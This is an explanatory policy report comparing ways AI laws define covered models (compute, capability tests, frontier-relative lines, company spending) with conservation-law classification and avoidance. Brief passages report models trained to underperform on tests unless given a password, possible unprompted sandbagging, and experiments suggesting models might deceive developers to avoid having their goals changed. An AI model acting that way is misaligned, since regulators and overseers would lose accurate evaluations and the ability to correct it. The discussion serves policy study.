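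| Enlarging a trained model and continuing its training | 20 to 76 percent |
| Using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer | About 100 times |
| Using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more per answer, in mathematics and coding | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Distillation can sometimes save more compute than this. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, the larger model it learned from, with only 3 percent of the compute used to train that teacher. This saving depends on someone having already trained the teacher, so distillation spreads existing abilities more easily than it creates new ones.

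In reinforcement learning after pre-training, the developer gives the model problems to attempt and rewards successful answers, which teaches it to reason at length before replying. On some tests, these "reasoning models" were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but beat it on several tests, including one of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI had used a smaller model and concentrated on the later stage of training. Epoch AI expected this fall in compute to be temporary, since GPT-6 would probably use more.

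*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives pre-training compute as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and the computation used to answer users have both become more important. The EU and California partly address the first change by counting reinforcement learning towards a model's total compute, but neither counts the computation spent on answering users.

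That omission could matter a great deal, because a model can improve its answers by writing out a longer chain of reasoning, or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. On Pistillo and Villalobos's figures, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26 if it used 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the better one costs $1 to $10. That is too expensive for a free chatbot, but it would hardly deter someone who needed a single dangerous answer. Adding this computation to the training total would not work well, because the developer cannot know in advance how much a customer will use.

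### Whether to raise the line or lower it

The two kinds of drift seem to call for opposite remedies. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either handle far more models or raise the threshold over time. *The Closing Window* concludes that if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below the threshold, regulators must lower it.

The disagreement depends on which dangers the law is meant to address. Some dangers don't depend on how a model compares with others. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon is no safer because better models exist, so a law aimed at that danger should keep covering it. Such a law is mostly right to cover a growing number of models, and its error is to miss equally capable models trained with less compute. Other concerns, such as abilities that nobody has studied yet, apply only to models near the frontier. For these, a fixed threshold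 comes to cover too many models as old levels of compute become ordinary.

The AI Act defines its upper tier relative to the most advanced models, but the dangers it lists include help with weapons, which can be dangerous however a model compares with others. The Commission would raise the compute threshold if it followed the definition, but would probably lower it if it focused on the dangers. Defences can also improve, so an ability that is dangerous in 2026 may be manageable in 2030. That is a reason to reassess the danger, but it does not justify letting the threshold change automatically.

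Species lists can also change size without a matching change in risk. In taxonomic inflation, this happens because the criterion for what counts as a species changes, even though the animals don't. Threshold drift has the opposite cause, since the threshold stays fixed as models change. Citing one published description of a species therefore keeps a wildlife statute's coverage stable, but fixing the number in an AI law makes coverage less stable.

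AI regulators could still borrow one method from conservation research. Researchers checked whether splitting the world's birds into more species had changed their average extinction risk. Similarly, a regulator could test a sample of newly covered models and another from just below the compute threshold, to see whether the threshold was increasingly covering low-risk models or missing high-risk ones.

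### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these problems. They argue that compute only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look, and that someone can then examine what each one can do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, describes compute as perhaps most useful as an initial metric.

There is good evidence that training compute tracks capability at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, separating the effect of compute from general progress and from differences between companies. Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the leading models, whose training runs had grown about 5,000-fold. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language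 Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best score that models could reach with a given amount of pre-training. On four of six tests, estimates from older models still held for newer ones, which is hard to reconcile with the highest estimates of how fast efficiency is improving. In mathematics, however, the best attainable score kept rising.

Away from the frontier, compute is a much poorer guide to ability. Across all 809 models, it explained only about a third of the differences in performance. Mertens and colleagues also found that the compute needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small ones. Two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. As frontier models grow, a fixed threshold ends up among ordinary models, where compute predicts ability less well, so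 the threshold becomes a worse filter over time.

The defence also depends on where the line is. A first filter should be set low enough to catch too many models, because a closer look can release the harmless ones, while a dangerous model below the line may never be examined. At Tadepalli's rate, regulators would have to lower the line tenfold every 30 months to keep covering models with the same ability. That would be a lot of work, because a lower line covers many more models. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models probably above 10^23, about ten times as many as on its list above 10^25.

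Regulators would then need enough skilled staff to sort through the models covered. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically knowledgeable officials grant exemptions quickly. Regulators would also need accurate compute figures from developers. Outsiders often have to estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, and when Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Such estimates are also of little use as a first filter, because anyone who has the test scores has already begun to examine the model more closely.

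This defence fits the EU's rules better than the American ones, because rebuttal and designation let the Commission consider more than compute. In California, and in New York from 2027, no official examines a model's abilities before the duties apply. Those duties are fairly light, so covering a model by mistake is less of a burden, but a capable model below the threshold still goes uncovered.

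## How companies and landowners avoid a regulated category

Over time, a fixed threshold covers the wrong models even if nobody tries to avoid it. Regulated parties also often try to avoid coverage, and conservation researchers have measured how they do it. A landowner may legally cut down a forest before a rare bird moves in, and a snake dealer may commit fraud by exporting a wild animal with papers that describe it as farm-bred. The dealer's method is a form of *category gaming*, which means changing a thing's form, label or paperwork so that it falls outside a covered category while its risk stays the same. There is much less evidence about AI companies, and most of it is predictions.

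### Logging before the woodpecker arrives

The red-cockaded woodpecker lives in the pine forests of the American South and usually nests in trees more than 70 years old. Under federal guidelines from 1985, a private landowner with a colony had to preserve 60 to 300 acres of pine. A neighbour with equally suitable trees but no birds had no such duty, and could avoid it permanently by felling the trees before any birds moved in. A 1996 guide from the National Association of Home Builders called this the "scorched earth" technique.

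The landowner's choice comes down to a simple comparison, which Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, set out formally. Cutting early pays if

p × L > C

Here p is the probability that woodpeckers settle on the land and officials find them, L is the income the landowner would then lose, and C is the cost of cutting before the trees reach their most profitable age. One estimate from the 1990s put L at about $196,000 for the 200 acres that a colony needed. If C were $10,000, cutting early would make financial sense whenever p was above about 5 percent.

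To test whether landowners behaved this way, Lueck and Michael used a US Forest Service inventory of randomly chosen forest plots. They kept 1,199 privately owned plots in North Carolina that could have become woodpecker habitat. Surveyors visited each plot in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90, and owners logged 385 of the plots in between. Lueck and Michael counted the known colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot, since the birds may travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. They then estimated how the number of nearby colonies affected logging, allowing for the age, species and value of the trees, the quality of the site and the type of owner.

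An owner of 50-year-old trees had a 44.1 percent chance of logging them during the period if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9 percent chance if there were 171. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees two to three years younger on average. Lueck and Michael think this is probably because a few owners changed their plans drastically, since the average would fall by three years if one owner in ten started cutting at 40 years instead of 70. After officials barred Ben Cone, a North Carolina landowner, from logging 1,500 of his 7,200 acres to protect 12 colonies, he clear-cut other land that might have attracted more.

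Lueck and Michael estimate that, over the whole region, this difference of 6.8 percentage points means owners cut between 5,090 and 15,144 extra acres of mature pine in six years, enough for 25 to 76 colonies. Most of those colonies would have been in the Sandhills, which had 371 colonies left in 1990 and an official recovery goal of 500.

These estimates are rough. The effect was not statistically significant for colonies within 5 miles, where it should have been strongest, possibly because some of those plots already had woodpeckers, which prevented logging. The high-density figures come from just five Sandhills counties, so anything else that made owners there cut early would look like an effect of the law. The study could not measure how much forest the law saved by stopping owners who already had birds from logging, so it does not show that the woodpecker would have been better off without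 protection.

Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* separately reached a similar result, finding that landowners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut their timber, and more likely to clear-cut when they did.

*Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael 2004) found much less early logging in a later survey of 530 North Carolina landowners. It covered 1993 to 1997, after officials had roughly halved the acreage they required for each colony and become more willing to negotiate. If the softer rules explain the drop, the survey supports the original finding, because a permanent peculiarity of the Sandhills would have kept causing early logging after the rules changed. But the survey also had poorer timber data and left out forest companies. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael 1998) had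 found that companies responded to the risk of regulation and other private owners did not, so the later survey may have found less early logging because it excluded the owners who respond to that risk.

Some owners in the survey sell fallen pine needles as garden mulch, which they can keep doing if woodpeckers arrive. These owners did not cut early near colonies and may even have waited longer, which fits the comparison of costs. Income from needles reduces the estimated loss from $196,000 to about $102,000, so with the same $10,000 cost, cutting early would pay only if the probability of regulation were above about 10 percent.

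The incentive to log early came from the regulatory definition of "harm", which the government withdrew in 2026. If the courts uphold the withdrawal, landowners who have woodpeckers will be much freer to log, and those who don't will have less reason to log before the birds arrive. However, an owner who expects a future government to restore the definition may log before that happens. Similarly, after North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months as they would in a normal year.

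### Wild snakes with farm papers

The green python is a small tree snake that collectors prize for its colours. Indonesia protects it, so dealers may export only snakes bred in captivity. The exporting country marks the snakes' papers with the code for captive-bred animals under CITES, the wildlife trade treaty.

To check these claims, Lyons and Natusch (2011), in *Wildlife laundering through breeding farms*, surveyed wildlife traders in eastern Indonesia, where people catch the snakes. Between August 2009 and April 2011 they recorded 4,227 illegally caught wild pythons. They traced snakes from there to breeding farms in Jakarta that were to export them as pets. From the traders' monthly estimates, they calculated that people caught at least 5,337 a year, and concluded that at least 80 percent of the pythons Indonesia exported were caught in the wild.

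The 80 percent figure is approximate. *Green python Morelia viridis* (Waller and Lichtschein, 2015) shows that more than half of the yearly catch estimate depends on a single trader on the island of Biak. It also puts recorded imports at about 4,000 snakes a year, fewer than the estimated catch, so many of the captured snakes apparently never reached a foreign buyer. Some died on the way. *Snake laundering rampant in the Indonesian reptile export market* (Mongabay, 2011) reports that the researchers saw hundreds that were starved, sick or dead.

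Other evidence strongly suggests that laundering is widespread. TRAFFIC's *Wildlife trade from ASEAN to EU* drew on visits to every registered breeding facility in Indonesia and found that, for most species and companies, commercial breeding did not appear to happen. Boelen's python is an even clearer case. Indonesia ended its quota for wild ones in 2001, and exporters have since declared every Boelen's python they ship as farmed or captive-bred. Yet CITES records show fewer than ten successful breedings in over thirty years of attempts by zoos and expert keepers.

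CITES defines captive breeding strictly. A breeding operation must have produced a second generation of offspring, or use methods that can reliably do so. But the definition is hard to enforce, because an inspector looking at a live snake cannot tell whether it came from a farm. Traders also have a reason to pass off wild snakes as captive-bred, since catching a snake costs less than breeding one.

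An exemption can serve the same purpose without false papers. For example, the International Whaling Commission allowed countries to kill whales for scientific research, and Japan used this exemption to kill about 330 whales a year. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ordered Japan to end its Antarctic programme. The court examined whether the programme's design and catches were reasonable for its stated research, so it did not have to decide Japan's real motive.

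### Look-alikes, eggshells and safe harbours

Wildlife law has several ways to make avoidance harder or less attractive. One is to protect species that are not in danger because they resemble species that are. Both CITES and the Endangered Species Act allow this, as with the scarlet macaw. Such a listing is deliberately over-inclusive, and it burdens honest traders in the more common animal. CITES also advises against protecting only part of a species when inspectors would struggle to tell products of the protected animals from products of the unprotected ones. IFAW, an animal welfare group, used that advice in 2025 to oppose loosening the rules on giraffes, whose bones and skins people trade as carvings and leather.

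A related rule prevents dealers from avoiding the treaty by crossbreeding listed animals. CITES's *Animal hybrids* treats a hybrid with a listed species in its recent ancestry as if it were a full listed species. New York's original RAISE Act similarly covered models distilled from frontier models, but the state later dropped that provision.

Better proof of origin would help prevent laundering. Lyons and Natusch examined 139 eggshells from five python species and proposed that breeders submit a shell for every snake they export, so a farm could export no more snakes than it had shells. CITES members also agreed in 2016 to review trade in animals declared as captive-bred. CITES says the review is meant to help governments check that an animal came from the breeding system stated on its papers.

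Waller and Lichtschein consider legalising some trade in wild green pythons, since the species is widespread and current levels of trade do not threaten it overall. Exporters would then have less need to pass off wild snakes as captive-bred to get them through customs. They might still do so to sell them, because hobbyists prefer captive-bred snakes, which tend to be healthier.

The most promising remedy for landowners has been to remove the penalty for having good habitat. In 1995 the Fish and Wildlife Service started its first *Safe Harbor* programme in the North Carolina Sandhills. An owner agreed to protect the woodpeckers already on the land, and in return faced no further restrictions if more arrived. An owner with two colonies who let the forest mature and ended up with five would still have to protect only two. This removes most of the reason to cut the trees early, but it leaves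 the owner free to undo the improvement later.

AI developers face a similar problem if thorough testing can only add to their duties. Testing for dangerous abilities may produce evidence that puts a model in a higher regulatory tier, and a developer that doesn't test will have no such evidence to report.

### Predicted avoidance of the AI Act

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) classify ways companies might avoid the EU AI Act without breaking it. They use the term *avoision* for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Such conduct must comply with the letter of the law, defeat the law's purpose, and cost the company less than full compliance. They cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17 percent to development costs.

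They classify avoision by whether it targets the Act's scope, its exemptions, or the categories that determine how strict the duties are. The table pairs an example of each type with a parallel from another field and the rule that comes closest to addressing it.

| Target | Predicted behaviour | Parallel from another field | Closest answer in EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Run the AI abroad, and have a person there send only her own decision to Europe | When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers made similar ones with radiation and chemicals | Article 2 covers foreign systems whose output someone uses in the EU |
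| Exemptions | Organise commercial development as research | Whaling for "research" | Scientific research must be the sole purpose |
| Tier | Present a tool for schools as a general-purpose model | Chrysler designed a car to count as a light truck, which had easier requirements | Under the draft guidelines, a product sold for broad use includes the high-risk uses its provider has not consistently excluded |

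According to a recital, the Act covers foreign systems to prevent circumvention, but this leaves a gap. A company could argue that Europeans received a person's decision, not the AI's output. A court might well reject that argument if the person merely repeated the software's recommendation, but it would be harder to reject if the person had also considered other evidence.

Yew and colleagues also suggest that a tool that only advises people might not be autonomous enough to meet the definition of an AI system. This is one of their weaker predictions, because the Commission's guidelines require very little autonomy and count recommendations as outputs.

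Another predicted tactic is "reverse AI-washing", in which a company surrounds its AI with ordinary rule-based software and presents the whole product as not being AI. The Commission's draft rule against splitting a high-risk system into parts would help if the regulator knew what the product contained. A look-alike approach would help more. For example, California's rules on automated decisions can cover even a spreadsheet, so a company there gains nothing by hiding the machine learning.

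Requiring research to be the sole purpose does not help much when a company later uses a research team's dataset or model in a product. The product must comply once it is on the market, but by then the company may be unable to work out how the team chose its data. Yew and colleagues also expect companies to release models as open-source while withholding what others would need to use them. The Commission has since limited this by reading "open-source" strictly in its guidelines on general-purpose models.

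The predictions about tiers are the most varied. A developer might use compute-saving methods to stay below 10^25 operations, or report only the benchmarks on which its model does badly. A company that uses someone else's system might steer it with written instructions, because retraining could modify the system enough to make the company its provider. Researchers have also trained models to do badly on a test unless the user supplies a password. Yew and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen cars that reduced their emissions only during testing, but a provider that did this to mislead the Commission would probably be breaking the law, which they define as evasion.

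### What companies have actually done

Most of this classification is prediction. Yew and colleagues acknowledge "little documentation of avoision in the wild" and base their argument on how companies responded to rules in other fields. That is a reasonable way to find weaknesses in a law, but it cannot show how many companies will exploit them. The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so companies have had little to gain from avoiding them.

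Two examples in the 2025 paper are closer to observed behaviour. AI companies already sell schools and universities products they call general-purpose. Yew and colleagues suggest this may be the predicted tactic in practice, though general-purpose products may equally be what students want to use. The recruiting software company Workday has proposed AI rules that would apply only when AI is a "controlling" factor in an important decision, which could exclude software that only combines several signals for an employer. However, proposing a narrower definition is lobbying, which Yew and colleagues leave out of their classification.

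The best record of how companies respond to an AI definition comes from New York City's hiring law. One employer chose not to use automated tools for jobs in the city, which spared its applicants the risk from those tools. When an employer says only that it does not rely solely on such tools, the effect is harder to judge, because the employer may have changed its hiring process or just its wording.

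Researchers could look for signs that developers are avoiding compute thresholds, much as Lueck and Michael looked for early logging, without having to prove anyone's intentions. If developers were keeping models below 10^25 operations to avoid the EU's upper tier, there should be unusually many models just under the line and unusually few just over it, but not among models planned before the law. Public data are currently too poor for this test because outsiders' estimates of training compute are often wrong by enough to move a model across the line. Regulators could run the test if developers near the threshold had to report their training compute.

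Even a clear cluster might not be a sign of avoidance, because a smaller model is cheaper to run and a developer may train one for commercial reasons. Lueck and Michael were able to compare similar forests with different numbers of woodpeckers nearby. The closest equivalent for AI would be to compare developers that sell in Europe with those that do not.

### Who classifies, and who has to prove it

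In conservation law, officials decide which species to list. Environmental groups petition to add species, and builders and ranchers petition to remove them. Their motives may be selfish, but someone is usually willing to pay for evidence against a doubtful classification. Outsiders can gather much of that evidence themselves by studying museum specimens or sequencing a bird's DNA.

Companies that make or use AI usually classify it themselves. Providers decide whether their software is an AI system and whether it is high-risk, developers count their own training compute, and New York employers decide whether their hiring tools are covered. Choosing the less regulated category saves them money, though a cautious company may choose the stricter one to avoid a fine. Job applicants would often prefer a hiring tool to be covered, but they rarely know how it works or even that an employer used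 it.

It therefore makes sense for AI rules in general to put the burden of proof on the company, as Colorado does. Under the Endangered Species Act's old definition of "harm", American wildlife officials carried that burden and had to show that damage to habitat had actually killed or injured an animal. *Pit Bull or Paper Tiger?* (Taylor, 2026) attributes the Act's declining power on private land partly to the difficulty of proving this and partly to a lack of enforcement.

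The AI Act already requires a provider that claims an exemption from the high-risk tier, and a developer that contests the upper tier for general-purpose models, to justify the claim. But a company that decides its software is not AI, or has no listed use, does not have to record its reasons. Suppose the maker of Shortlist could argue either that its program performs a narrow procedural task or that its old statistical method falls outside the definition of AI. Only the first argument requires a written assessment and an entry in a public database, so a company with a weak case has a reason to choose the second.

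Legislators could close this gap by requiring any company that sells software for a use listed in Annex III, but treats it as outside the Act, to briefly explain why in writing. This would need an amendment, because the Act places no duties on software that is not AI. Companies would have to write a page for some harmless products, but most software would be unaffected because few products are sold for deciding who gets a job, a loan or a place at university.

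The company should not always bear the burden of proof. It would be unreasonable to make every small developer prove that its model is harmless, because doing so is expensive and perhaps impossible. For a model below the compute threshold, the Commission has to make the case for adding it to the upper tier. This is sensible as long as the Commission can obtain the information it needs.

Putting the burden of proof on the company also achieves little if nobody checks what it submits. Python exporters already had to show that their snakes were captive-bred, and many used false papers. Eggshells would be better evidence because they are harder to fake and easy to inspect. For training compute, the nearest equivalent may be a cloud company's record of how many chips a developer rented and for how long, since a business other than the developer holds that record. Yew and colleagues would go further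 and have independent assessors judge a system's risk, though they note that the Act limits outside assessment for now because certifiers lack experience with AI.

Regulators could also offer to decide in advance whether a product is covered. In the early 1990s, landowners around Austin, Texas, could have their land surveyed for the golden-cheeked warbler, another endangered bird. If the land was unsuitable, the Fish and Wildlife Service would confirm this in a "bird letter", which could raise a plot's value by as much as 25 percent. AI companies might volunteer evidence for a similar letter if customers valued it, as a bank buying a hiring tool probably would. But bird letters rewarded owners whose land had no habitat, and some owners near Austin were destroying the trees the warbler needed. A letter about software would also have to expire when the product changed, which could be within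 weeks.

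## Capability tests, moving frontiers and company size as alternatives to compute

Lawmakers can define advanced AI by what a model can do, or by how close it comes to the best models of the day, instead of by training compute. They can also regulate any developer above a certain size, regardless of its models.

These measures become available at different times, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that this limits which duties a law can attach to each one. If a developer learns only after release that its model is covered, it is too late to follow rules on choosing training data.

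| Measure | When the developer can know it | Who else can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Whoever runs or monitors the data centre |
| Test results | After training | Anyone with enough access to the model |
| Distance from the best models | After training, and again whenever a better model appears | Anyone with access to both models |
| Spending or revenue | From budgets and accounts | Financial auditors |
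| Number of users | After release | Hardly anyone, if people download the model and run it themselves |

### Defining a model by what it can do

President Biden's 2023 executive order began with a capability definition, which *Legal Considerations* reproduces. A "dual-use foundation model" had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well at seriously dangerous tasks, or "could be easily modified" to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so a chatbot that refused questions about nerve agents still met the definition if it retained the ability to answer them.

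The order did not specify what score would count as performing well, and its reporting duties initially relied on a compute threshold. The definition's minimum size was also a weakness because it would have excluded the free version of the protein model ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters, regardless of its capabilities.

California's legislators first used capability as a ground for exemption. One draft of SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, required developers to decide before training a model whether they could make a "positive safety determination" about it. Another draft offered a "limited duty exemption" to developers who gave reasonable assurance that a model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. Under both drafts, developers had to predict the capabilities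 of a model they had not yet trained.

The version the state senate passed in May 2024 also covered some models based on their capability, by comparing their expected performance with that of a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could apply this test before training, but they would have had little to compare their models with because, by Maldonado's account, no model passed 10^26 operations until Grok 3 in 2025.

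### Where capability tests fail

A definition that depends on actual test results cannot apply until training is over. By then the developer has paid for the training, and the finished model can leak or be used inside the company. Regulators can still require approval before release, but it is too late to set conditions on the training.

Benchmarks can also become *saturated*, meaning that the leading models answer almost everything correctly and the test no longer separates them. This does little harm to a law with a fixed cut-off, such as one that covers every model scoring above 60 percent, even if many models now score 98. The May 2024 draft had a different problem. It referred to benchmarks in common use, but researchers tend to abandon saturated ones, and a newer test would have no scores for 2024 models unless somebody ran those models on it.

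Some scores are low on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A developer can arrange this, as with the models that hide an ability behind a password, and a capable model might also hold back without being told to. The evidence for the second possibility is indirect. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites early experiments suggesting that models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but adds that experts disagree about whether models would do this outside the laboratory. The executive order's phrase about easy modification covered a model whose hidden ability a tester could bring out with a little extra training, but it would have helped only if the tester suspected that the model was hiding something.

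Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that a capability definition discourages testing, when the public currently depends mostly on developers to find dangerous abilities. This is a strong argument against using capability as the only criterion, but a much weaker one if the law uses some other measure to decide who must run the tests, because a developer then gains nothing by staying ignorant.

Officials can also judge capability without publishing a definition. In August the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". This approach lets officials react to abilities nobody foresaw, but a developer cannot tell before training whether it will be allowed to sell the model.

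### From "or" to "and" in SB 1047

Many definitions join two tests with "and" or "or", and that choice largely determines whether the law misses dangerous models or catches harmless ones. Suppose each test misses 20 of every 100 dangerous models and wrongly catches 20 of every 100 harmless ones, and the two tests err independently.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed, per 100 | Harmless models covered, per 100 |
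|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 20 | 20 |
| Either test ("or") | 4 | 36 |
| Both tests ("and") | 36 | 4 |

If two tests each miss 20 percent of dangerous models and their errors are independent, a rule that covers models flagged by either test will miss 4 percent of dangerous models, while a rule that covers only models flagged by both will miss 36 percent. Real tests often make the same mistakes, which brings both figures closer to the 20 percent missed by a single test.

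In May 2024, SB 1047 would have covered a model based on either its compute or its expected performance. The final version required a model to meet a compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. The developer would estimate that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. For a fine-tuned version of a covered model, the thresholds were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

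At first the cost condition would have changed nothing, because 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million. On the chips that trained the hypothetical model Heron, running at half their peak speed, that takes about 56 million chip-hours. The cost condition would have begun to exempt models once a chip-hour cost less than about $1.78. At 89 cents, a developer could have used almost 2 × 10^26 operations without being covered. Legislators had fixed the $100 million in the statute, so coverage would have kept shrinking as computing became cheaper.

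Which word is better depends on how burdensome the duty is. SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, and it would have let the attorney general sue for damages. Legislators had some reason to avoid imposing those duties on the wrong company. If developers only had to notify an agency that a model exists, it would be worth covering 36 harmless models to avoid missing 32 more dangerous ones.

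### Lines that move with the best models

A relative definition covers whatever is near the frontier at the time. In their proposal for independent audits of AI developers, Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art across a wide range of tests. They quote a similar definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. That definition covers a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

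The Forum's version covers only models, so it could overlook abilities that come from the software around them. But it is clearer about which models to compare against. It counts only widely deployed models, so a rival's secret model does not change the threshold. "State of the art" could include unreleased models, in which case only the companies that own them would know where the threshold is.

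Suppose a model called Osprey comes out in January 2027 with the best score yet, 70 out of 100, and can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. A rival scores 75 in April 2027. Under either definition, Osprey is covered only until April 2028, although it can still guide the amateur after that. It may be more dangerous by then, since it probably costs less to run and more people may have copies. If another company trains an equally capable model in June 2028, that model is never covered.

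Dropping Osprey would be reasonable if the duty were only to study unfamiliar abilities, but not if it were to guard the model against theft or watch for misuse. Maldonado wants Congress to commission a definition that keeps up with capabilities, so that the law picks out both the current technological frontier and the greatest future risks, though these can be different models, as in Osprey's case.

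The number of covered models also depends on the pace of progress. If the best score rises from 70 to 90 in a year, every general-purpose model that scores between 70 and 90 is covered, but very few are if it rises only to 72. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this effect. Saturation makes the problem worse, because once the leading scores are all between 98 and 99, a difference that could be chance may decide whether a model is covered.

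A relative line is also hard to plan around, because a developer's duties depend on what its rivals release. A developer that is nearly a year behind could avoid those duties by delaying its release for a few weeks, until the line has moved past it. Brundage and colleagues recognise that cruder measures are more predictable for companies and easier to administer. They offer the 12-month line mainly for research and policy discussion, and want any legal version to be easy to change.

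The EU AI Act's upper tier is also relative, since it refers to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but a model does not leave it automatically. If Osprey's training compute exceeded 10^25 operations, its provider would have to persuade the Commission that Osprey was no longer among the most advanced models. The Commission would at least review Osprey before the provider's upper-tier duties ended, although it would mainly consider how advanced the model was rather than how dangerous.

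Brundage and colleagues suggest a better solution for specialised systems, which score badly on general tests but may be dangerous in one field. A definition could have one threshold for general ability "or" others for particular risks, and meeting any one of them would be enough. Osprey would drop below the general threshold in 2028 but stay covered by the biology threshold.

### Regulating the developer by what it spends

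Ball and Ramakrishnan would base a law's coverage on the company instead of the model. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and they suggest a law could count spending on computing alone.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some of the most serious failures do not come from any particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if a weaker one can supply information about making biological weapons that a very capable one lacks. They compare AI developers to banks. A failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky, whereas a pill usually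 remains as safe as it was when it left the factory. American law accordingly regulates many financial firms as companies, but drugs product by product.

This approach also avoids the legal question of whether a modified model, such as a distilled version of Heron, counts as a new one. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on new abilities in anything it was training, storing or selling, and report major decisions in between.

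Counting a company's spending raises some of the same difficulty. The sample law counts only spending on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at roughly human level or above. A robotics company would have to decide whether its research was that general, and a company that used the same chips to train models and to answer customers would have to divide the cost. Still, companies already divide costs between activities for other purposes, and their total spending changes more slowly than training methods do.

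A developer might try to split its research among several companies, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already see through such arrangements in banking, bankruptcy and labour law. They also expect any attempt to be obvious with only five to ten American firms at the frontier. These arguments are convincing for a group under one owner, but less so for a partnership in which one company pays for the chips, another does the research, and neither controls the other.

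The harder problem is that a company-size threshold can miss a small firm with a strong model. Bommasani and colleagues warn against general measures of company size for this reason, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They note that OpenAI and Anthropic may also look small by measures such as number of employees, while a huge company in another industry could qualify just by experimenting with AI. Counting only AI spending would exclude the huge company but could still miss DeepSeek.

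Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large developers would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer to this beyond making critical infrastructure more resilient. They still think regulating those developers would be necessary, because new kinds of danger are likely to appear first at the companies with the most powerful systems. That is a good reason to give those companies special duties, but not to exempt everyone else from all duties.

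California's SB 53 uses both a compute threshold for coverage and a revenue threshold for the heavier duties. According to the California State Assembly, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition. They also excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

Revenue is easier to verify than research spending, but a laboratory can spend billions before it sells much. The usual reason to exempt companies with low revenue is that they cannot afford to comply, which hardly applies to a company that trains a model with 10^26 operations. At $1.78 per chip-hour, that company has spent $100 million on computing, so it can probably afford to write a risk framework.

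Another draft statute by Ball counts users. Its threshold is 25 million Americans a month, averaged over a year and added up across affiliated companies. This test suits harms that grow with the number of people exposed, but it would miss a model that its developer uses only internally.

### Who the federal bills would cover

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the main proposals for regulating frontier AI. The first, the Great American AI Act, was a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's definitions largely follow the state laws, and that the main change is to require revenue above $50 million even for an ordinary "frontier developer."

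In July the two representatives introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which puts more weight on spending. The table compares it with the earlier draft and with California's law. All three start from a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Text | Further condition for basic duties | Condition for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None | Revenue above $500 million a year |
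| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Revenue above $50 million | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | None | "Large": revenue above $50 million *and* at least $1 billion of AI spending, over 36 months |
| | | "Very large": revenue above $5 billion *and* at least $10 billion of AI spending, over 36 months |

The June draft would have required all large developers to hire licensed outside organisations to check their compliance and assess their safety measures, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require this only of very large developers. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers must publish a risk framework and have an independent auditor check each year that they follow it. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases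 a model and notify the government of critical safety incidents.

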